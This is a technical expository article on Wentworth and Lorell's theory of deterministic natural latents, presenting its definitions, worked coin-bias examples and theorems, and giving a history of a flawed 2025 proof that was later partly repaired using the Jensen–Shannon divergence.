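# Deterministic natural latents in the work of John Wentworth and David Lorell

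## What natural latents are, and what makes one deterministic

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model. It accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common, and an observer can estimate it from either part alone. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, and his collaborator David Lorell introduced the idea at the end of 2023. They wanted mathematical conditions under which two minds that model the same world differently must still share a concept. A natural latent is deterministic when each part alone nearly fixes the latent's value.

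*Why Care About Natural Latents?* opens with an example in which Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers. Alice's model contains a variable for the die's bias, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that anything inside Bob's network corresponds to it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, connect this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularized the point that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures.

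In practice, different minds' concepts seem to match quite often. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to search through every conceivable meaning. Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that many kinds of minds converge on roughly the same abstractions of the physical world, and that these are mostly the ones humans use. He added that these abstractions come mostly from the small amount of information about any region that stays relevant far away from it. Natural latents are an attempt to turn part of this into theorems.

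### Measuring information in bits

The entropy of a variable Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures how uncertain Y is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die roll has log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. If Y is the die roll and X is whether it landed odd or even, three equally likely values remain after learning X, so H(Y|X) is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits.

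Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Suppose someone picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then flips the chosen coin twice. The two flips share 1 bit of information, but they share none once you know which coin was picked.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. If a coin always lands heads and Q gives heads a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit per flip. Wentworth and Lorell write each of their conditions as a factorization of a joint distribution, and they use a KL divergence to measure how far the condition is from holding. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, use an equivalent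 form that is easier to read, in which each of these divergences becomes a conditional mutual information.

### The two definitions

The observables X1 and X2 are the two parts of the world, and both agents assign them the same joint probabilities. A latent Λ is a variable that an agent adds to the model. The post that introduced the framework, *Natural Latents: The Math*, defines a latent by its distribution given the observables, P[Λ|X1,X2]. The bias of a die is a latent in this sense, because any set of rolls yields a probability distribution over the possible biases.

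Λ is a *stochastic natural latent* to within ε bits if it satisfies

- mediation: I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε
- stochastic redundancy: I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε

When ε is zero, mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, and redundancy means that once either observable is known, the other adds no information about Λ.

Λ is a *deterministic natural latent* to within ε bits if it satisfies the same mediation condition together with

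- deterministic redundancy: H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε

Deterministic redundancy is the stronger demand. The definition of conditional mutual information gives

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

and the last term is never negative for a variable with discrete values. So I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ H(Λ|X1), and likewise with X1 and X2 exchanged. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore a stochastic one with the same ε. The gap between the two errors is H(Λ|X1,X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has seen both observables.

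That uncertainty can be large. In the comments on *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural*, a reader gives the example of a foggy mirror and the feeling on one's skin, which both depend on the temperature of the room. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin, but neither observation reveals the exact temperature.

Adding independent noise to a latent can make it a much worse deterministic natural latent without making it a worse stochastic one. *Natural Latents: The Math* takes the bias of a coin as a latent over many flips, then adds the roll of an unrelated die, or the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day in 2033. If the added part N is independent of the flips and the bias, the mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors stay the same. But the deterministic redundancy error H(Λ|X1) rises by H(N), which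 can be arbitrarily large.

### The biased die

This kind of noise is easy to remove, but a die of unknown bias poses a harder problem. In *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, a July 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell imagine rolling such a die in two batches of 1,000 rolls, X1 and X2. The batches are independent given the bias, and either one is enough to estimate the bias well, so the bias is an approximate natural latent.

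The arithmetic is simpler with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After 1,000 flips, an observer knows the bias to within roughly 0.03. A second batch of 1,000 narrows the estimate by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. This half bit is the stochastic redundancy error. It does not shrink when both batches get longer, because the second still doubles the data. It is small only relative to the information the batches share, which grows with their length and is about 3.9 bits for 1,000 flips each.

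If the bias is written to six decimal places, it has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits of uncertainty, and one batch removes only 4.4 of those bits. The first decimal is usually clear, but the digits from the third decimal on are close to guesswork, because biases of 0.612345 and 0.612346 produce practically the same flips. Because of these low-order digits, H(Λ|X1) is about 15.6 bits, and every further decimal adds another 3.3 bits.

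Rounding gets rid of the uncertain digits, at a price. Suppose the latent records only whether the coin favours heads. One batch almost always settles that question, but a variable worth 1 bit can explain at most 1 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share. These are the errors, in bits, for several latents over the two batches of coin flips:

| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy error (each) | Deterministic redundancy error (each) |
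|---|---|---|---|
| Bias to six decimals | about 0 | 0.5 | 15.6 |
| The same, plus ten flips of an unrelated coin | about 0 | 0.5 | 25.6 |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 holds the bias | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Whether the bias exceeds one half | at least 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

The division into tenths is a fair compromise. Its three deterministic errors add up to about 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for the three stochastic errors of the full bias.

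A small ε means little by itself, as the last row shows. A constant is always a natural latent to within I(X1;X2) bits, so a latent is interesting only if its errors are well below that. A coin's bias fails this test when the observables are two single flips. The flips share only 0.08 bits, while the bias has a stochastic redundancy error of about 0.2 bits. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives this as a case with no good natural latent, because one flip is far too little data to identify the bias.

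The observed frequency of heads in all 2,000 flips can't replace the unknown bias as the natural latent Λ. Using it would remove the uncertainty about the low-order digits, since the two batches together determine the frequency exactly. But someone who knows the total number of heads and has seen the first batch can subtract to get the exact count in the second, so the batches are strongly dependent given the frequency. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the same point about a long series of die rolls, and warns that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve it. The slight uncertainty that remains about the bias keeps the two batches independent.

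### The exact case, and why it does not carry over

When all the errors are zero, none of these compromises arise. Take two observables with four values each and the following joint probabilities:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

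The table splits into two blocks. Either X1 or X2 alone determines the block, and the two variables are independent within each block. The block label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent.

Every exact natural latent, stochastic ones included, requires a table of this form. Redundancy with zero error means that X1 alone, X2 alone and the pair all give the same distribution over Λ, for every pair of values that can occur together. Moving from one nonzero cell to another in the same row or column leaves this distribution unchanged, because the two cells share a value of X1 or X2. The distribution is therefore constant across each block, and the observables carry no information about Λ beyond the block label. If some value of Λ were compatible with two blocks, then even given that value, X1 would reveal the block and so something about X2, which would violate mediation. Each value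 of Λ must therefore belong to a single block, and X1 and X2 must be independent inside it. In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent thus always comes with a deterministic one, the block label, and whatever else Λ contains is noise. If the table has no zeros, there is only one block, and an exact natural latent exists only when X1 and X2 are independent.

Information theorists had already studied this structure in the early 1970s, when Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much randomness two people could extract in common if each saw only one of two correlated sources. According to *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023), the amount is zero unless the joint distribution has blocks, and it reaches its theoretical maximum only when the sources are independent within each block.

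A small amount of noise can destroy the exact structure. Banerjee (2015), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information*, takes a distribution like the one in the table and moves a small probability δ into the empty cells. Gács and Körner's common part then falls from 1 bit to 0 for any δ above zero. Yet very little has changed. If δ is one percent and Λ is the block in which X1 falls, X1 determines Λ completely, X2 leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it, and the mediation error is still zero. Real observables nearly always have some noise, so any useful version of the theory has to tolerate errors. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* accordingly treats exact natural latents as "measure-zero objects".

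Allowing errors brings back the problem with the coin. In a table of the number of heads in the first batch against the number in the second, the likely cells form a continuous band along the diagonal. The band has no gaps that would divide it into blocks, so every cut separates pairs of counts that often occur together. The proof for the exact case also fails, because moving from one cell to its neighbour now changes the distribution over Λ slightly, and enough of these small changes lead from a coin that rarely lands heads to one that nearly always does.

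### What "approximately determined" means

In a footnote to the July 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell say they use "approximately determined" to mean low conditional entropy. They leave open whether this implies that some function of the observable equals the latent with high probability, but it does. If H(Λ|X1) = ε, an observer who sees X1 and guesses the most likely value of Λ is right with probability at least 2^(−ε), because the entropy of a distribution is never less than −log₂ of its largest probability. If ε is 0.1 bits, the guess is right at least 93 percent of the time.

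A reliable guess of Λ does not imply low conditional entropy when Λ has very many values. Suppose the best guess is right 99 percent of the time, and in the remaining 1 percent Λ is equally likely to be any of 2^1000 other values. The conditional entropy is then about 10 bits. The theorems use low entropy, which is the stricter requirement.

The same post assumes approximate determinism at the outset. Wentworth and Lorell made this assumption because it makes the proofs much shorter and the error bounds better, and because they expected it to suit their typical applications, such as the meanings of words. They use it to prove that a deterministic natural latent is unique up to relabelling, but they do not prove that one exists wherever a stochastic natural latent does. They conjectured this in April 2025, and it stayed open until Lorell published a computer-checked proof in August 2026, in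 *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*.

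## What a deterministic natural latent guarantees, and what the guarantee assumes

The main theorem about deterministic natural latents compares two latents over the same observables. Let Λ be a mediator, so that X1 and X2 are nearly independent given Λ. Let Λ′ be what Wentworth and Lorell call a redund, a latent whose value each observable nearly fixes on its own. Then Λ nearly fixes Λ′ as well:

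H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2)

*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. If information can travel between the ends only through the pipe, any information present at both ends has passed through it.

### The proof

Start by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that X1 removes and the part that remains:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1)

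The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty. To bound the other term, put X2 alongside Λ′, which can only increase the information about X1, and expand:

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2)

The final term is at most H(Λ′|Λ,X2), which is at most H(Λ′|X2). Adding the pieces gives the theorem. The argument does not restrict how Λ and Λ′ are related, which will matter when the latents belong to different agents.

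Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables each variable depends on directly. Their proof uses the "dangly bit lemma". If X determines Y to within ε bits, meaning H(Y|X) ≤ ε, then attaching a copy of Y to X in any diagram containing X raises the diagram's error by at most ε. The copy adds error only if the rest of the diagram has information about Y that X lacks, and that information is at most H(Y|X) bits.

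The proof begins with the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2, whose error is the mediation error. Attaching one copy of Λ′ to X1 and another to X2 adds at most H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2), respectively, to the error. Deleting X1 and X2 cannot increase the error, and it leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. In this diagram the two copies are independent given Λ, but they always have the same value, which is possible only if Λ determines that value. The diagram's error is exactly H(Λ′|Λ).

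### Smallest mediator, largest redund

A deterministic natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. If its three errors are each at most ε, then:

- Any other mediator fixes it, to within 2ε plus that mediator's own error. It is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other one contains its information.
- It fixes any other redund, to within ε plus that redund's two errors. It is the largest redund.
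- Any two such latents fix each other to within 3ε, so a deterministic natural latent is unique up to relabelling.

The guarantee of uniqueness is weak when the errors are large. In the coin example, one latent records which tenth of the range contains the bias, and its errors add up to about 1.6 bits. Shifting every boundary by 0.05 gives a second latent with nearly the same errors. Someone who knows the original tenth still lacks 1 of the roughly 3.4 bits needed to identify the shifted interval. The theorem allows a discrepancy of up to 1.6 bits.

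Wentworth and Lorell give a tighter example with the same coin. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, that is, whether most flips were heads. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, and the first batch's median is a redund. The first batch (X1) determines this median exactly, while the second (X2) leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. The median is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit.

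Wentworth and Lorell use 0.058 bits for both redundancy errors and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The correct error for X1 is zero, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and the true figure is about 0.04 bits. The median does not determine the bias, since it barely helps distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

### Translating between Alice and Bob

In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of X1 and X2. Each agent has a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a deterministic natural latent.

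The "if" part follows because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is a redund. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X1 as his latent. X1 is a mediator, since X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. Alice's guarantee covers this choice, so X1 must determine her latent. Bob could also have used X2, so X2 must determine her latent too. Together, these two requirements are deterministic redundancy. The assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator rules out trivial cases such as a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use.

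The same argument works with errors. If every exact mediator determines Alice's latent to within ε, her redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if her redundancy errors are at most ε, any exact mediator determines her latent to within 2ε.

In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic redundancy and showed a weaker result, that Bob can reproduce Alice's latent only up to random noise. His latent contains everything the observables reveal about hers, but hers may also include unrelated randomness, such as a coin flip.

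That version also needed the two latents to be independent given the observables. To see why, let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips, and let Alice's latent be a third flip, N. Let Bob's latent record whether N and X1 match. Each latent alone is pure noise and passes the stochastic tests exactly, but together they determine X1. Alice can prevent this by redrawing her latent from its distribution given the observables, using fresh randomness. The problem does not arise with deterministic redundancy, because N has a redundancy error of one bit.

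These results turn part of the natural abstraction hypothesis into a conditional statement. If a deterministic natural latent exists over two parts of the world, then any agent that makes the same predictions about those parts, and whose latents explain the dependence between them, has the natural latent's information in its own latents. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and chaotic motion makes distant chunks nearly independent given the temperature. They suggest that scientists could test for the same conditions to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives within general relativity.

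The theorem does not show that Bob has a separate variable for temperature, or how to find one if he does. If he predicts X2 directly from a full record of X1, then X1 is his mediator, and the theorem implies only that one can compute Alice's latent from X1, which was already part of the latent's definition. The result is more informative when Bob keeps only a compressed summary of X1 and predicts X2 from that. The summary is then a mediator, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from it.

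Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds would represent natural latents directly. A system with limited bandwidth has a reason to use the smallest mediator, and a system with unreliable inputs has a reason to track the largest redund. This is plausible, but they have not proved it.

### When Alice and Bob disagree slightly

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. Wentworth showed in June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, that a small KL divergence between their distributions does not imply a similarly small difference between their natural latents, as it ideally would.

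Suppose someone sends a random string X1 of a million bits through a channel, and X2 is the string received. If the channel works, the two are identical and the string is an exact natural latent. If the channel is broken, they are independent and a constant is an exact natural latent. Alice assigns a probability of 2^(−50) to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

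The string is still a natural latent for Alice to within about 2^(−30) bits, and so is the constant for Bob. Their distributions diverge by about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. With longer strings and smaller probabilities, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence.

Fifty bits is a large disagreement, and a single transmission would almost certainly settle it. But much smaller disagreements also cause problems. Suppose Bob instead thinks the channel has a one in a thousand chance of being broken. The divergence between the two distributions is then less than 0.04 bits in either direction. Yet the received string leaves Bob with an average of 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the string sent. That is only 0.1% of the string, but far more than one would expect from the divergence.

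Wentworth considered replacing KL divergence with another measure of closeness, but wanted to keep KL divergence because of its links to thermodynamics. Another option was to define natural latents relative to a single true distribution of the environment. He also looked for latents that are more stable under changes of belief. One candidate consists of a fresh draw of X1 given X2 and a fresh draw of X2 given X1. In the channel example, Alice and Bob still disagree about how likely each value of this latent is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the strings. An addendum to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* extends this to a general bound but calls it "mediocre" because it grows with the number of observables. The redrawn strings are also mostly noise when the channel is broken, so this latent isn't deterministic.

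A commenter on the post doubted that the instability was a flaw, since one short neuroscience paper can change how its readers model the brain. The same commenter suggested that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis. This works in the channel example if the latent is the string when X1 and X2 match, and the label "broken" when they don't. It is then a deterministic natural latent for both Alice and the original Bob, with errors of about 2^(−44) bits. Alice can hardly distinguish this latent from the string itself, but the string alone does not work for Bob.

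*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, which Wentworth published in August 2024, gives a related theorem about weighted mixtures of several distributions. If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture and stays so when the weights change, it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. His motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

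For redundancy, the error under one distribution is at most the mixture's error divided by that distribution's weight, so the bound guarantees little when the weight is tiny. Alice's redundancy error for the string is about a million times 2^(−50) bits. Dividing by the broken channel's weight of 2^(−50) gives a million bits, which is the actual error when the channel is broken. The latent that includes the label "broken" has redundancy errors of at most about 1 bit, whatever the weights.

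### What else the guarantee requires

Alice and Bob must also divide the data into the same X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as two regions separated in space or time, and they allow the agents to disagree about everything else. The requirement is less restrictive if Bob's latents explain all the dependence among small pieces of the data, because those latents then mediate between any two groups of the pieces. The grouping still affects whether a natural latent exists, as it did with single coin flips and long batches.

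Often there is no good natural latent to translate. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a June 2026 post, takes X1 to be a fair bit and X2 to be a copy of X1 with a 10 percent chance of being flipped. They share 0.53 bits, but the simplest exact mediator contains 0.87 bits. If Alice uses X1 as her mediator and Bob uses X2, each latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so neither determines the other.

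*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the smallest possible errors for natural latents over two variables with a joint normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.5, the variables share 0.21 bits, and every stochastic natural latent has at least one error of 0.085 bits or more. At 0.99, they share 2.8 bits, and at least one error is about 0.2 bits or more. Deterministic natural latents can't do better, because their redundancy errors are at least as large. A useful shared concept therefore needs observations that overlap strongly, so that the error is small relative to the shared information. Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents don't always exist, and suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world where they do.

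People may also care about things that no pair of observations settles. For example, two video recordings of a conversation may each leave it unclear whether a speaker was sincere. Sincerity is then not a redund over the recordings, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another agent's model contains it. The observables don't have to be sensor readings, so one could choose some that are more closely tied to sincerity, such as the speaker's private thoughts at two different times. But Alice and Bob would then have to agree in their predictions about those thoughts, which neither of them can check.

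### Criticism of the research programme

The best-known criticism predates natural latents. In March 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on abstraction and found its technical claims oversold. His main complaint was that a central theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and so did not apply to windows, of which there are finitely many. That complaint does not apply to the theorem above, which needs only two variables and has explicit error bounds. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents*, from June 2026, quotes Soares welcoming the idea of finding a common format for concepts but doubting this line of research. It also says that the programme is not yet a mature theory with theorems that lead to predictions and experiments.

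Newer doubts are about how far the mathematics applies to the world. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks learn similar representations. Sceptics reply that these networks were trained on photographs, text and code made by people, so they may be similar more because of the shared data than because of any structure that every mind would find. This objection weakens the case that natural latents exist for most of the concepts people use, but it doesn't affect the theorem.

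Another limitation is that a natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables, while real concepts often apply to only some of them. Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables. *A summary of condensation*, a March 2026 comparison of the two theories, gives the example of points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. Points in the same cluster share its centre, neighbouring clusters share the centre of their group, and all the points share information about the clusters' shape. Condensation represents each of these shared pieces of information with its own latent. It also has its own theorem about when two agents' latents agree. The comparison derives the exact agreement theorem for natural latents as the special case of this theorem in which every latent is empty except the one shared by all the observables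 and those that belong to a single observable.

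## The 2025 proof and the error in it

The guarantees about translation apply only to deterministic natural latents, but many obvious examples, such as the bias of a coin, are only stochastic. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever two observables have a stochastic natural latent to within ε, they also have a deterministic one to within roughly ε. An error 2 or 3 times larger would be acceptable, and anything much beyond that would be a judgement call. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones, so they ruled out small-ε approximations unless the solver could prove that these held for every ε. They might also pay part of the prize for a counterexample, depending on how plausible similar conjectures remained.

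Wentworth and Lorell preferred deterministic natural latents because they are conceptually and mathematically simpler, but saw their lesser generality as a drawback. A proof would remove that drawback and also make stochastic natural latents more useful in practice. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to find in data, because it is enough to look for three variables of which any two are nearly independent given the third.

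### An earlier claim

Wentworth and Lorell had made a similar claim without proof in *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023). They defined a "standard form" that replaces each value λ of a latent with the function x ↦ P[X=x|Λ=λ], where X is the pair of observables. This merges values that give the same probabilities, so unrelated noise such as the rainfall in Honolulu drops out. They stated that a natural latent in standard form is always approximately a deterministic function of the observables.

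This is wrong if "approximately deterministic" means low conditional entropy, and the coin's bias, written to six decimals, is a counterexample. Neighbouring biases give slightly different probabilities for the flips, so the standard form keeps them as separate values, and the low-order digits stay as uncertain as before.

When a reader asked where the proof was, Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had largely moved away from the standard form and recommended ignoring it. By June 2024 they had added to the post a uniqueness proof that assumes approximate determinism.

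### The argument of August 2025

After spending most of four months on the problem, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, titled *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof starts from a stochastic natural latent Λ with errors of at most ε. It also assumes that every pair of values of X1 and X2 can occur, which rules out the exact block structure.

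The proof begins by resampling Λ, drawing a fresh value Λ* from P[Λ|X2]. The draw depends only on X2, so X1 adds no information about Λ* once X2 is known, and I(Λ*;X1|X2) is exactly zero. The other redundancy error, I(Λ*;X2|X1), may grow. A day earlier, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) had argued in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that this error is at most 9ε.

The same bound also applies to mediation. The three conditions on a stochastic natural latent are symmetric in X1, X2 and Λ, so one can treat X1 as the latent and the other two as the observables. Redrawing X1 from X2 produces the same joint distribution as redrawing Λ from X2, so the ninefold bound on redundancy, applied to X1, limits the mediation error of Λ* to 9ε.

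Wentworth and Lorell next replace Λ* with a latent that is at least as good on all three errors and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no error can fall without another rising. The redundancy error that was zero for Λ* stays zero. To find out what such a latent looks like, they minimize a weighted sum of the three errors. They get the first-order conditions by setting the sum's derivative with respect to each probability P[λ|x1,x2] to zero.

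If two values of the latent, λ and λ′, can both occur with the same value of X2, subtracting their first-order conditions leaves one term that depends only on x1 and another that depends only on x2. These terms can cancel for all x1 and x2 only if both are constant, so λ and λ′ imply the same distribution over X1.

Merging λ and λ′ then leaves the mediation error unchanged, because the merged value predicts X1 exactly as λ and λ′ did. It also can't raise the redundancy errors, because it only discards information about the latent. Once all such values are merged, no two values of the latent can occur with the same value of X2, so X2 determines the latent. The latent's remaining uncertainty given X1 then equals its stochastic redundancy error, which is at most 9ε. The result is a deterministic natural latent with a mediation error of at most 9ε and redundancy errors of at most 9ε for X1 and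 0 for X2.

In the comments, Wentworth and Lorell explained how the proof would apply to the foggy mirror example, where the latent is the temperature of the room and goose pimples are the second observable. They would first draw a temperature at random, given the state of the mirror. They would then improve this latent until it is Pareto-optimal and merge its values where the proof allows. The resulting latent is roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another reader noted that this works only if goose pimples appear over about the same range of temperatures as the fog. The proof does not specify how to improve the latent, so it would show only that a suitable one exists.

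### Why the ninefold bound fails

The argument for the ninefold bound starts by shrinking the errors. It defines a new latent Γ that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a fixed blank value. This multiplies the redundancy errors by p, both before and after resampling. So if any latent breaks the bound, one with arbitrarily small errors also breaks it, and it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.

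For tiny errors, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the KL divergence between P and Q with 2 Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice the squared Hellinger distance. Unlike KL divergence, Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, because it is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. This let them go from P[Λ|X2] to P[Λ*|X1] in three stages, each with an average length of at most √(ε/2). The whole path is at most three times that length, and squaring it gives a factor of 9.

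In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake, which Gillen explained in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The Hellinger approximation is accurate when Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome that matters. But the shrinking step multiplies P and Q by the same factor for every outcome except the blank value, so Q/P doesn't change for those outcomes.

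Suppose that P gives outcome 0 a probability of 100z and Q gives it a probability of z, with outcome 1 taking up the rest. For small z, the KL divergence in nats (units of about 1.44 bits) is

100z ln 100 − 99z ≈ 361z

while the approximation gives 2(10√z − √z)² = 162z. Both go to zero with z, but the true value is always about 2.2 times the approximation. If P is a million times Q instead, it is about 6.4 times the approximation, and this factor has no upper limit.

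Wentworth and Lorell at first doubted that there was a problem, because the terms the approximation leaves out do go to zero. But those terms go to zero no faster than the ones it keeps. Wentworth and Lorell accepted that the problem was real after checking the code and the algebra.

A two-bit example shows that the theorem itself is false. Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of it, except that when X1 is 0, X2 has a one-in-a-million chance of being 1. Let Λ be 0 when X1 is 0, and a fair coin flip when X1 is 1. Once X1 is known, X2 gives no further information about Λ, so one redundancy error is zero. The other, I(Λ;X1|X2), is about half a millionth of a bit.

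Let Λ* be Λ redrawn from X2. When X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, the original Λ was always 0, but Λ* is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. Given only that X1 is 0, the probability that Λ* is 1 in this way is one in two million, a surprise of about 21 bits. The error I(Λ*;X2|X1) is about 5.1 millionths of a bit, or 10 times the original error. Making the mismatch a thousand times rarer adds another 5 to this ratio, so no fixed multiple of the original error can bound the new one. The theorem assumed that every combination of values has a positive probability, but giving the missing combinations a tiny probability hardly changes the result.

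This Λ is a poor mediator, so the example refutes the resampling theorem, which assumes only redundancy, but is not evidence against the conjecture. Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had a ratio above 10. Another had a ratio above 9.77 even with the mediation error counted among the original errors, so the ninefold bound fails even if the mediation condition is added. They then found a counterexample whose ratio goes to infinity.

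Both teams had first mistaken the violations for rounding errors. Gillen spent a day trying to trace the supposed bug. Similar results had been dismissed by Wentworth and Lorell, whose published search had found a worst case of about 8ε, which seemed to support the theorem. In the two-bit example, the ratio passes 9 only when the chance of a mismatch falls to about five in a million, and a numerical search can easily miss probabilities that small.

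While investigating the counterexamples, Wentworth and Lorell said they were more than 80 percent sure that they had found a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a large part of their theory. This was too pessimistic, because the uniqueness theorem doesn't use resampling and the translation result in their September 2025 paper assumes deterministic redundancy from the start. Harwood soon reported numerical results in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* suggesting that the conjecture was still true. Wentworth and Lorell later added a notice to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* saying that one step of the August proof was invalid and that they had been unable to repair it.

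### A gap in the merging step

The merging argument also fails, so a sound resampling theorem would not have completed the proof. Suppose that the mirror (X2) is foggy half the time, and that goose pimples (X1) match its state 90 percent of the time. Let Λ be a report of the mirror's state that is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether or not there are goose pimples. Then one redundancy error, I(Λ;X1|X2), is zero, and the other redundancy error and the mediation error are 0.21 bits each.

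According to the proof, some function of the mirror's state must do at least as well on every error. But the mirror's state has only two values, so any function of it is either a copy of it or a constant. A copy has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, and a constant has a mediation error of 0.53 bits.

The proof goes wrong when it switches from Pareto-optimality to minimizing a weighted sum of the errors. When an error is at zero, a small change in the latent raises it only in proportion to the square of the change, but can lower the other errors in direct proportion to the change. A Pareto-optimal latent with an error at zero therefore need not minimize any weighted sum that gives weight to the other errors. If all the weight is on the error that is already zero, the first-order conditions hold automatically and give no information about the latent. The example doesn't refute the conjecture,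 because the largest error of the copy is only about 2.2 times that of the noisy report.

### The Jensen–Shannon repair

Wentworth and Lorell first tried to repair the resampling step while keeping KL divergence. With help from a language model, they proved a bound on the error of predicting Λ from X2 by first predicting X1 and then using X1 to predict Λ. The KL divergence between the true distribution and these predictions is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. The bound is correct, but it averages over the original Λ, whereas the resampling theorem has to average over Λ*. In the two-bit example, the highly surprising outcome never happens with Λ but sometimes happens with Λ*.

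On 31 October 2025, Lorell, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, changed the measure of error instead. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so Lorell could add up the stages of a path without any approximation for small errors. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the JS versions of the errors I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2), and let ε_med be the JS version of the mediation error. If one redraws Λ from X1, the first redundancy error becomes zero, and the other two errors satisfy

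- new redundancy error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²
- new mediation error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)²

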